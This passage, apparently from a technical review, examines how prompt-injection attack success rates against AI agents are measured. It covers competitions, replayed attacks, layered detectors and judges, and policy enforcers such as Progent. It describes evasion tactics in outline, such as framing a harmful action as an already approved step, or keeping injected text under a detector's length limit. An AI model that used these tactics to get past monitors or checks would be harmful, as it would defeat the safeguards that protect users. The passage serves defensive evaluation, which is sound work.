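The LLM judge also flagged 99.4% of the main-phase attack texts that had triggered the tool. Almost a third of the teams that tried level 4 still got past the judge, because they could keep trying until they found one of the rare texts it missed.

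Several design choices make the challenge realistic. Participants could attack only by email, and at levels 3 and 4 a search first had to retrieve the email. They never saw the assistant's reply, its system prompt or the exact name of the email tool. They knew how each defence worked, which is plausible for a real attacker because most of the designs are public.

Other choices gave participants more help than a stranger would get. After every attempt, they learned whether the search had found the email, whether a detector had flagged it, and whether the tool call, address and content were correct. They knew what the user would ask about and faced no penalty for failure. The assistant had an invented mailbox and could perform only one harmful action. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge this narrow scope, which they chose so that they could compare results across 64 combinations of level,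 model and defence.

### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with a wider range of tasks. The security company Gray Swan ran it for three weeks, with 464 participants, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools for work such as shopping or healthcare, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and did not reveal it in its final reply to the user. Another seven tested only the action, and two tested only the reply. Code checked the action and an LLM judged the reply.

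Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates per attempt are much lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 and broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

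Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injection, because participants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew the exact action required. But each rate is the share of all participants' attempts that succeeded, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do much better than 0.5%. Nasr and colleagues warn that many entries in open competitions come from inexperienced people or people who submit the same thing repeatedly, which can make the average misleadingly low.

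The organisers also tested the models without their usual protection. They asked providers to switch off the filters around the models, and they turned off reasoning on most models that have it.

### Replaying 2,679 successful attacks

The researchers then took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and replayed each attack once on all 13 models, leaving out the computer-use attacks for models that cannot read images. Success rates ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. The rate depended heavily on which model an attack had originally succeeded against.

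| Model originally broken | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% when repeated | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5 | 163 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

Attacks that broke the most robust model worked on every other model, while attacks that broke weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more general weakness to overcome strong safety training. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry, and injections that succeeded against GPT-5 also succeeded against other models 82.5% of the time on average.

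The same pattern could arise if the scenarios in which people broke Opus 4.5 are easy to attack on any model, because attacks from those scenarios would then succeed widely whatever their wording. Separating the two explanations would require comparing attacks within the same scenario, but the matrix pools attacks across scenarios. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which Dziemian and colleagues say may inflate the transfer rates. With only 44 attacks, the 95% interval for the lowest rate, 44%, runs from about 30% to 59%, even if the attacks are independent.

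Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model those attacks had originally broken, so replaying attacks can make a defence look more effective than it is. Suppose the email assistant's testers collect 100 attacks that each worked once on the undefended product, and only 60 would work a second time. If the testers add a useless filter and replay every attack once, the filter will seem to have blocked 40. To avoid this, they need to replay the attacks on the undefended product as well and compare the results.

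### How selection affects a replay score

Replay sets contain attacks that succeeded against an earlier system, so they favour models unlike that system. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied this effect in ordinary language tests. Keeping only the questions that were hard for one model lowered scores generally, but the ranking of models depended on which model was used as the filter. In smaller experiments on questions that people had written to fool a particular model, that model's scores fell the most.

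The Gray Swan set contains 344 attacks that broke Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 that broke Opus 4.5. A new model vulnerable to exactly the Gemini attacks would have a replay ASR of 12.8%, while one vulnerable to exactly the Opus attacks would have a replay ASR of 1.6%. The second model would look eight times safer only because participants had found fewer successful attacks on Opus.

Changing the software around a model can also make old attacks fail. *INFUSE* (2026) took attacks that had worked on a simple coding agent and replayed them in two other agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model, task and text. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) worked again. Some of the rest may have failed by chance. However, an attacker who targeted Claude Code from the start would have written attacks for its tools instead of reusing old ones.

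The success rate of a reused attack also depends on which defence it was written to beat. *CounterSteer* replayed successful attacks from a human red-teaming challenge on a different model. Attacks written to get past spotlighting worked 4.5% of the time (4 of 88), and those written to get past an LLM judge worked 38.9% of the time (14 of 36). *CounterSteer* acknowledges that this test replayed existing attacks and did not let attackers adapt to its own defence.

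Another problem with published attacks is that developers can train on them. Dziemian (2026) explains in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a summary of the Gray Swan results, that AI companies receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models to train defences. Gray Swan withholds the rest so that future tests remain valid. It has published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B, which it chose because they had failed on every closed model. That makes them safe to release, but a tester who replayed them on one of those closed models would get an ASR near zero whatever the model's real weaknesses.

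Prizes influence which attacks people write. In LLMail-Inject, each additional team that solved a challenge reduced its value by 15% for everyone, so a challenge solved by ten teams was worth less than a quarter as much as one solved by a single team. This drew effort towards the hardest defences. Teams also earned nothing for finding a second way to break the same defence, or for making an unreliable attack reliable.

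### Near zero on old attacks, broken by new ones

*Render Before Reading* tested models with seven fixed templates and then with new attacks from human experts and two automated methods. The table shows the results without the paper's own defence.

| Model | Fixed templates | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 97.6% |

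The two columns use different cases. *Render Before Reading* ran the templates on 130 AgentDojo pairs from all four workplaces, and the new attacks on at most 45 pairs from Banking. This difference probably explains little of the increase for Haiku 4.5, since three of the templates averaged only 2.2% on a subset from Banking and Workspace.

Both columns can be correct because they measure different things. Even if 1,000 old attacks all fail, other kinds of text could still succeed often. Haiku 4.5 may resist the templates because its developer trained it on similar ones, or because those techniques no longer work on newer models, but neither would protect it from a new technique.

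Attack sets therefore become less useful as models improve. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested six models on AgentDyn, and a static attack had a success rate of zero on several of them. An attacker model trained against GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded against all six without further training. An attacker model seems to stay useful for longer than the texts it has written, because it can write new ones for each scenario.

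Old attacks from a richer source can also reveal weaknesses that templates miss. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed LLMail-Inject attacks on models that were not in the challenge, and counted any unauthorised use of the email tool as a success. The ASR was 32% against Meta SecAlign, compared with under 5% on earlier benchmarks, and 22.8% against GPT-5, compared with at most 0.2% on earlier tests of agents.

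Detectors also perform differently on newer attacks, some worse and some better. The updated version of Prompt Shield caught 67.8% of the main-phase attacks that had triggered the tool, but only 48.7% of those from the second phase, when participants were writing against that version. A TaskTracker detector built on the model Phi-4 improved from 88.1% to 99.8%.

### People or automated search

People seem better at finding new kinds of attack. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, participants together broke every scenario that the automated search had missed. Many LLMail-Inject attacks read like ordinary work email, which helps explain why the text classifier missed so many of them.

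Automation is better than people at making repeated attempts. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on Crucible, a website where users attack LLMs to solve security challenges. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used automation and 47.6% of those they attempted by hand. On some creative challenges, people who succeeded by hand were about five times faster than those who used automation.

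Automation may not have caused the whole difference. Users chose whether to automate, and those who could write an attack program were probably more skilled already. The researchers also classified any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so the automated group includes the most persistent users by definition. Attackers on Crucible sent their prompts directly to the model, so the result may not apply to injections hidden in email.

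Attacks written by people cost more than automated ones. For *Render Before Reading*, seven experts spent 144 hours attacking four models, at a cost of about $20,000. Of the 2,894 attacks they submitted, 386 worked on at least one model, or about $52 per working attack. The Gray Swan prizes come to less than $5 per success, but that figure leaves out the time of participants who won nothing. An attack program such as AutoPI needs less than a second of GPU time per attempt, although someone has to build the program first.

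A tester can also rerun a program with the same settings on every defence in a matrix, whereas people gain experience between one defence and the next and choose where to spend their time. The Gray Swan organisers tried to limit this by hiding the models' names and showing the models to each participant in a random order. Most models drew between 130 and 160 participants, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still received about 19,600 attempts and Opus 4.5 about 12,000. Counting teams, as Abdelnabi and colleagues did, stops one team's repeated attempts from affecting the result, but the result still depends on which teams took part. If only the best teams attempted the combined defence, its 16.6% makes it look weaker than it would if every team had attempted it.

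Evaluators can pool all the attacks that people and programs find and replay the whole pool on every system. *Render Before Reading* did this with six models, with and without its defence. Even with identical attacks, the comparison favours systems that received less attention while people were writing them. Human experts attacked only four of the six models, so the other two faced no human attacks written specifically for them.

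People can also supply the ideas for attacks and have a model write them. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the successful second-phase attacks into 12 families of technique and write 500 new attacks from them. GPT-5.4 wrote these without feedback from the targets, and 90 worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. A search that started from those families and revised the attacks that failed would probably find more that work, and testers could repeat it with the same budget for every defence.

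## Whether the defence tested is the defence deployed

An ASR applies only to the version of the defence that the testers ran, however good the attack. If the company releases the email assistant with a looser detector threshold or a newer model, the detector's 60 successes in the adaptive row no longer apply to the product.

### The parts of a defence configuration

The defence configuration is everything active during a test that can change whether an attack succeeds. The table lists its main parts and a common way each differs between test and product. The last column shows whether that difference would make the ASR higher or lower in the test than for the same attacks against the product.

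| Part | Difference between test and product | ASR in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The test uses another version | Higher or lower |
| System prompt | The test leaves out the product's security instructions | Usually higher |
| Detector and threshold | The test uses a stricter threshold, which flags more text | Lower |
| Response to a detection | The test counts flagged text as stopped, but the product only shows a warning | Lower |
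| Tool permissions | The agent has fewer tools in the test | Lower |
| Confirmation steps | The test approves every action automatically | Higher, unless users approve everything too |
| Output checks | The test leaves them out | Higher |
| Monitoring and account blocking | The test lets the attacker try without limit | Higher after many attempts, the same after one |

Testers can easily misjudge how much a new model version helps if they only replay old attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests of its models up to May 2025. Of 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, 92% succeeded on that model, but only 18% succeeded on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on attacks of this kind. The researchers then ran the black-box search TAP against Gemini 2.5 itself. In a scenario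 where a calendar invitation tries to extract the user's passport number, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 100% on the older model. The researchers acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without this second test.

Testers may not know which version they tested. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, requested Claude Opus 5 as one of several LLM judges, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was a field in the response data naming the model that had answered.

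The position of an instruction in the prompt can matter as well as its wording. Shi and colleagues found that explaining prompt injection, with examples, before the outside text hardly reduced the ASR. When they placed a warning not to reveal private information after the outside text, the adaptive TAP attack had an ASR of 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. The two instructions also differed in content, but the researchers consider position the main difference. A product that used the same warning earlier in its prompt might therefore be much less secure than the tested system.

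The response to a detection is harder to specify when a person is involved. In Yang's study, each judge could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a person for review. One judge, recorded as GPT-5.5, should have blocked 560 actions but referred 47 of them. These count as caught if a reviewer stops them, but as missed if the product has no reviewer. Switching between the two ways of counting reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that referred cases most often.

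### Two layers that each let through 10%

Products usually combine several defences, but a matrix of attack success rates normally has a separate column for each one. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) identifies this as a gap in the literature, because the separate figures do not show the effect of combining defences, such as an input filter and an output monitor.

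Suppose the email assistant has two layers, and each lets through 10% of the same set of attacks. If their failures are independent, both layers fail on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the attacks. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, the second layer adds nothing and 10% get through. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂:

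ASR of both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. It is 0 when they are independent and, for layers with equal pass rates, 1 when they always fail together. In the example the square root is 0.09, so a moderate correlation of 0.5 gives 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%, which is more than five times the 1% for independent layers.

Yang measured such correlations for checks on agents' actions. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, such as shell commands and changes to cloud settings. One layer was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were LLM judges. The table shows the share of the 560 dangerous actions that each combination missed, counting referrals to a person as caught.

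| Pair | Each layer alone | Both, if independent | Both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed patterns and one LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The fixed patterns were less accurate than the second judge, but combining them with the first judge worked better because they failed on different actions from the first judge. A layer's accuracy alone can also exaggerate how much an improvement to it helps the full stack. When Yang added patterns for cloud services, the pattern layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, with referrals counted as misses. A stack that already had three judges gained nothing, because the judges had already caught all the cases that the new patterns caught.

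Some dangerous actions may be hard for any judge to recognise, so even judges that work in quite different ways would tend to miss the same ones. Yang estimated that this shared difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the correlation, depending on how difficulty and misses were defined.

These figures come from fixed actions, with no attacker trying to evade the checks. Yang warns against treating near-independence as protection against someone who searches for actions that both layers miss. An attacker who knows the patterns can write a command that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the patterns missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a test set from a field they covered poorly.

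An adaptive attacker also complicates the calculation, because the formula needs both layers' results on the same texts and an adaptive search produces different texts for each defence. An attacker might evade a filter for improbable wording by writing fluent sentences, but fluency would not fool a classifier that judges meaning. To beat the stack, a single text has to get past both layers and still make the agent do what the attacker wants.

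If the layers only block text, any attack that beats the stack would also beat each layer alone, so a perfect search could do no better against the stack than against its strongest layer. But some layers rewrite the text or add to the prompt, which changes what the next layer receives, and real searches are far from perfect. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that testers have to attack the assembled system.

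One study tested seven defences against jailbreaks separately and in combination, mostly on Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the combined defences had a higher attack success rate than the separate measurements predicted. They also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. Any layer can interrupt the user with a false alarm, so adding layers tends to increase false alarms even as it reduces successful attacks.

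Most of the stack's protection came from one layer, a classifier that judges whether a prompt or reply is harmful. Against a search that recombined fixed sentences, this classifier cut the ASR from 74% to 3%. Against an attacker model that rewrote its own prompts with a thirtieth of the search's budget, it let through 19% of attacks. A stack can look well defended because its best layer happens to be good at stopping the attack used in the test.

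An attack adapted to one layer does not test the whole stack. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector that fails if the attacker keeps the injected text below 100 tokens. The full set of detectors caught all 20 attacks of this kind, but only 22 of 30 paraphrased injections in long business documents. With only 20 attacks in the first test, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, and an attacker who had adapted to every detector might have done better.

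Google's tests include one real combination of defences under adaptive attack. On Gemini 2.0, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against the warning alone. On Gemini 2.5, it succeeded 94.6% of the time against the added training alone, but only 6.2% against the training and the warning together. That is lower than the 10.2% expected if the two defences worked independently (10.8% × 94.6%). The comparison is imperfect because Shi and colleagues measured the warning alone on the older model. Even so, the 94.6% figure by itself could mislead a company into concluding that the training was worthless in this scenario.

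### A filter that stopped every recorded leak

The layers discussed so far mostly try to recognise an attack. A product can also check what is about to leave the system, whatever caused it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tested an output filter of this kind. The study is by the University of Michigan and Swept AI, a company that sells security testing. The filter is ordinary application code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt.

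The researchers put three secrets, including an access token, into the system prompt of an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacking program using the same model sent ten messages per round and revised its best attempts for up to 500 rounds. It made more than 20,000 attempts against nine configurations: no defence, each of six defences alone, all six combined, and all except the output filter.

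The five single defences other than the filter all eventually broke. The researchers scored each reply from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret, and counted a defence as broken when a reply reached 0.9. Screening the user's messages failed first, in round 39, followed by security rules in the system prompt in round 49. The prompt sandwich lasted longest, until round 277. In its first 25 rounds it leaked nothing worse than a phrase of its instructions, so a short test would have made it look almost perfect.

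The scoring program detected no leaks from the two configurations with the output filter. The paper reports 15,000 attacks, although it also describes six runs of 5,000 each.

This zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter and the scoring program looked for much the same thing. The filter blocked replies that contained text from the system prompt, and the program recorded a leak only when it found such text. The researchers acknowledge that both methods miss paraphrased and encoded leaks, so a reply that spelled out a secret letter by letter would have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. The results show that the filter reliably blocked exact copies of the secrets, but attackers may still have learned them in other forms.

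The configuration without the filter also complicates the paper's conclusion that a model cannot protect itself. Each of the other defences had failed alone within 277 rounds. When the researchers combined them, 23 of 5,000 attacks (0.5%) leaked something, but none scored above 0.1. A single secret was worth 0.3, so by the study's own measure no attack extracted a secret.

Neither result extends to harmful tool calls. An output filter works when the defender has an exact list of strings to block, but no such list exists for actions. The email assistant may have a good reason to forward a contract to an outside lawyer, and the command that forwards it to an attacker may differ only in the address. The command also takes effect before the user sees a reply, so a filter on replies would act too late. A similar check on outgoing email could stop the assistant from sending a known password, but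 it could not distinguish a genuine payment from a fraudulent one without information about what the user wanted. The study also did not test indirect injection, because the attacker was the user and typed directly to the assistant.

### A policy enforced outside the model

Progent is designed to block harmful actions by checking each tool call against explicit rules. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested it with an attack written specifically for it. They point out that most earlier evidence for such defences came from fixed attacks. They work for LaunchSafe, a security company that builds its own tools on the same principle as Progent.

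Code enforces Progent's rules, but an LLM writes them and can relax them after reading a tool result. The adaptive attack targeted this LLM by presenting the harmful action as a routine, already approved step. Narisetty and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules. They combined the first eight user tasks in three AgentDojo workplaces with every attacker goal and repeated the whole test three times. The table shows the average ASR.

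| Workplace | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the mean rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one. The increase in Banking was roughly one more success in 72 cases. The researchers suspect that the milder wording needed to mislead the rule-writing LLM also made the agent less likely to obey the injection. The 2.6% rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. The attack was a single handwritten template, and no search was used to improve it after failures.

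The small model limits the result further. In Workspace, the agent ignored the injections even without Progent, so the defence could not be tested there. When the researchers asked the model directly to carry out the six attacker goals in Workspace, it managed only three. They left out Travel because the model fell into very long loops there. Averaging only Banking and Slack gives an attack success rate of about 39% without Progent, 6% with it, and 4% under the adaptive attack.

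A more capable agent would complete more of the user's tasks and probably more of the attacker's, so tests on a small stand-in model are a poor guide to a product's absolute attack success rate (ASR). The relative reduction in ASR may not carry over either, because a better model writing the rules could be harder to mislead or vulnerable in other ways. Tests by Progent's developers are somewhat reassuring, since they used GPT-4o and reported ASRs between 0.5% and 4.2% under the developers' own adaptive attacks.

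Persuasive wording alone cannot get past a fixed rule, because the code does not interpret the injected text. The attacker's simplest alternative is to stay within what the rules allow. If the email assistant may reply to anyone who writes to the user, an attacker could send a message and try to get confidential information included in the reply, and every tool call would comply with the policy. Narisetty and colleagues did not test an attack restricted to permitted actions, and they name it as their next question.

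An attacker can also target whatever decides which rules apply or when to make an exception. In Progent, this includes the LLM that writes the rules. Other systems label information as trusted or untrusted, and an attacker could get round the labels by tricking users into pasting hostile text into their own requests. If a system asks a person to approve exceptions, the attacker can try to make the approval request look routine, and people who see many of these requests may stop reading them.

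CaMeL, a defence that tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, can leak private information without any forbidden action. Its developers demonstrated leaks through indirect effects, such as an error that an attacker deliberately triggers. A test aimed only at the rule for sending email would miss these leaks.

### Settings that users would accept

In this test, Progent reduced mean utility under the fixed attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and in Slack from 47.5% to 20.8%. Each task also needed about 15 times as many model calls. If a company found the agent too slow and unreliable to release, it would have to loosen the rules or reduce the checks, and the ASR of 4.2% would no longer apply. Security and utility should therefore be measured on the same configuration, and on one that people would use.

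A detector's threshold largely determines how many attacks it catches and how many clean texts it wrongly flags. Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean text. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, but the developer still has to find that threshold before release. Jia and colleagues found that PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on one benchmark, but at its actual threshold it flagged 89% of clean texts as well as every attack. Another detector, Attention Tracker, had an AUC of 1.00 on a second benchmark and raised no false alarms, but it missed 69% of attacks because its threshold was too high.

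An email assistant with PromptGuard at that setting would have a very low ASR but would be unusable. Even a false positive rate of 1% means one false alarm a day for someone who receives 100 emails a day. Shi and colleagues set a filter for improbable wording to a false positive rate of 1%, and their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. A threshold that gives a certain false positive rate on one set of harmless texts may not give the same rate on another. Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted their detectors to block 1% of a set of general instructions, and the rate changed on other harmless texts. The email assistant's testers would therefore have to measure false alarms on emails like those their customers receive.

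Fine-tuned models have no threshold to adjust, but their utility can still look better than it is. To measure utility, StruQ's and SecAlign's developers had an LLM compare each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The defended and undefended models won about equally often, which suggested the training had done no harm. Jia and colleagues compared the defended versions of Llama 3 8B directly with the undefended original. StruQ's answers won 21.6% of the time and SecAlign's 36.4%, where equal quality would give about 50%. On a benchmark of ordinary language tasks with known answers, the original scored 0.65, the StruQ version 0.54 and the SecAlign version 0.48.

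Measured utility also depends on how difficult the tasks are. With most of the defences that *AgentDyn* (2026) tested, the agent completed more than half of its AgentDojo tasks under attack, and Meta SecAlign completed about 80%. On AgentDyn's more complex tasks, Meta SecAlign completed 53.4%. The undefended GPT-4o agent completed around 50% of tasks on both benchmarks, but every defence added to it sharply reduced that share on AgentDyn. Most of these defences had a very low ASR on AgentDyn, largely because they blocked legitimate work as well as attacks.

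The warning that worked well on Gemini has a similar drawback. It tells the model not to reveal private information, but a user might want the assistant to send a passport number to an airline. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the warning difficult to use in a product. The rates of 10.8% and 6.2% may therefore come from settings that few companies could deploy.

Measuring task completion can miss another kind of damage. Suppose a user asks for a translation of a customer's email that contains a sentence resembling an instruction. A defended model might leave the sentence out. The attack has failed and the translation reads well, but it is incomplete, and the user may never notice.

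*The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that detects these omissions. In one example, the task is to list the universities mentioned in a document, and the document contains an inserted question about which state Stanford is in. A model that answers "California" has obeyed the inserted text. A model that adds Stanford to the list has correctly treated the text as part of the document, while a model that lists only the other universities has ignored it. Security is the share of cases in which the model does not obey the inserted text, and fidelity is the share in which it keeps the inserted content that the task needs. The table shows some of the 48 configurations tested on 1,168 examples.

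| Configuration | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |

SecAlign and DefensiveTokens, another published defence, are almost equally secure, but with DefensiveTokens the model loses more than half of the content that the test measures. Whether this loss matters depends on the product. An agent that makes payments might do better to ignore a suspicious sentence, while a translation service has to keep it.

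No configuration scored highly on both measures, but the trade-off does not seem to be fixed. Hermon and colleagues trained a SecAlign model further to prefer processing the inserted text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On editing tasks, which they had left out of training, fidelity rose from 46.5% to 83.2% while security stayed above 99%. A buyer who saw only the ASR could not tell that one version damaged far more documents than the other.

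### Bare models and shipped products

Many published attack success rates describe a model without the software that surrounds it in a product. Shi and colleagues tested the core Gemini model and say that the public versions had additional guardrails. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defence, in every scenario at least one of their three attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time, and a highly successful injection cost less than $10 to develop. After the added training, TAP's success rate in the email scenario fell from 99.8% to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5.

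These figures were useful to Google, which wanted to know whether training had improved the model. They probably overstate how often the same attacks would have worked against people using Gemini in 2025, but the report does not show by how much. They may be more accurate for a company that builds its own assistant on the model without Google's guardrails.

Testing real agent software removes part of this uncertainty. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) attacked Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents. Their program proposes explanations of why an agent might be vulnerable, tests them with attacks, and keeps the explanations that repeated tests confirm. It then uses these explanations to write one attack for each new case. Its attacks had an average ASR of 47.0%, compared with 32.8% for the best other automated method.

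The configurations tested differed from the shipped products, although the title refers to "production agents". The researchers replaced the usual Anthropic and OpenAI models with MiniMax M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They also bypassed Claude Code's approval prompts so that it could run unattended in an isolated environment. The average of 47.0% includes many cases in which the attacker is the user. On AgentDyn, where all attacks are indirect injections, the rates were 25.0% in Claude Code and 20.2% in Codex.

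The study shows how much the surrounding software can matter. As a baseline, Mao and colleagues replayed the published attacks from DTap, a benchmark of direct and indirect attacks on agents that work with business, medical and file systems. They used the same models and attack texts in both agents, with 98 cases for each combination.

| Model | ASR in Claude Code | ASR in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.1% | 16.3% |
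| Kimi K2.6 | 36.7% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.1% | 36.7% |

Codex looks far safer than Claude Code when both run MiniMax, but more vulnerable when both run Kimi. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers connected the benchmark to each agent and restricted the agent's tools. Even so, a model's attack success rate in one agent is a poor guide to its rate in another, and a ranking of agents can depend on which model they run.

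Mao and colleagues also used their explanations to repair the agents, for example by adding an authorisation check before privileged actions. On AgentHazard, a benchmark in which the user is the attacker, the repairs lowered the average attack success rate by 41 percentage points, to 36.7% in Claude Code and 33.3% in Codex. They measured this by replaying attacks they had written before the repairs, so they did not test an attacker who knew about the new checks.

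The missing approval prompts are the part of the configuration whose effect is hardest to calculate. Users might stop most of the harmful commands that succeeded in these tests if they read every request carefully, but the prompts would hardly change the ASR if users approve requests out of habit. To measure the effect, testers would have to include people who are doing their own work and do not know which requests come from an attacker.

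## Whether the tasks and injections resemble real use

Testers who use the right attacker and the exact product planned for release can still get a misleading attack success rate, because the situations they invent may not resemble real use. A real user might make a vague request, the injected text might sit in the middle of a long attachment, and the harm might come weeks after the assistant read that text.

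### The parts of a scenario

Testers can vary the application, the user's task, the attacker's goal, the place where the injected text appears, and the length of the task. Suppose the email assistant's testers put the same injected sentence in every scenario, a request to send the latest contract to an address outside the company. The table shows how the result could still change between scenarios.

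| Part | First version | Second version | Likely effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The assistant can send email | The assistant can only read and summarise | The attack cannot succeed |
| User's task | Summarise this message | Deal with the requests in my inbox | The sentence looks like part of the job, so the attack is more likely to succeed |
| Attacker's goal | The latest contract is a confidential draft | The latest contract is a blank template | The assistant may comply more readily, but with little damage |
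| Surface and placement | The body of a short email from a stranger | The middle of a long document shared by a colleague | A detector may miss the sentence, and the assistant may trust it more |
| Length | One message and one reply | Fifty messages in one session | The assistant has more chances to act on the sentence, and more chances to lose track of it |

Some of these changes also affect what the assistant should do. A user who asks it to handle incoming requests may be happy for it to send a blank template to a stranger, so testers have to decide what the user has authorised before they can count an attack as successful.

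### System prompts from real applications

Many tests use very simple applications, such as a program that only corrects grammar. Cui and colleagues compared seven such laboratory tasks with 30 system prompts from GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that people build and share. They combined all 37 with 185 injected tasks and 21 attack instructions, phrases meant to make a model carry out the injected task. A full set of these combinations took 143,745 queries.

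On Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate was 11.86% for the laboratory tasks and 32.04% for the GPT prompts, with one GPT prompt reaching 65.95%. The GPT prompts were also more vulnerable on the other two models in the main experiment, Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini. Cui and colleagues attribute the gap to the broader scope of the GPT prompts. Any unrelated request stands out in a grammar checker, but an assistant that accepts almost any request can mistake an injected one for something else the user wants.

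The amount of attention Llama gave to the original instruction doesn't explain the gap well. Without an attack, the GPT prompts received more attention than the laboratory tasks. Under attack, the two groups had almost identical attention scores, even though their attack success rates differed by a factor of nearly three.

The paper describes all 37 as real-world applications, but seven are the laboratory tasks. To avoid harming real services, the researchers did not attack live products and instead ran published prompts on models they chose, without tools. The results therefore show that realistic system prompts matter, but not how vulnerable the original GPTs were.

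The definition of success may also widen the gap. An attack counted as successful if the response was relevant to the injected task and was not a refusal. Such a response is clearly a failure for a grammar checker, but less clearly so for a general assistant that answers a harmless extra question.

The choice of application can change which defence looks better. The next table shows the ASR on Llama 3 8B in a smaller test with 37 injected tasks.

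| Defence | Laboratory tasks | GPT prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.93% | 33.36% |
| Spotlighting with marked text | 4.23% | 23.56% |
| SecAlign | 0.39% | 10.18% |
| StruQ | 1.16% | 0.30% |

Spotlighting reduced successful attacks by 72% on the laboratory tasks but by only 29% on the GPT prompts. SecAlign did slightly better than StruQ on the laboratory tasks but far worse on the GPT prompts, so a company that tested only on laboratory tasks might choose the wrong defence.

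### Defences that work on some documents and fail on others

*PIArena* is a platform that runs the same attacks and defences on 13 sets of tasks, including answering questions, summarising and completing code. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on two of these sets, under a fixed attack that combines several well-known tricks. In SQuAD v2, the model answers questions about short passages, and in GovReport it summarises long government reports.

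| Defence | ASR on SQuAD v2 | ASR on GovReport |
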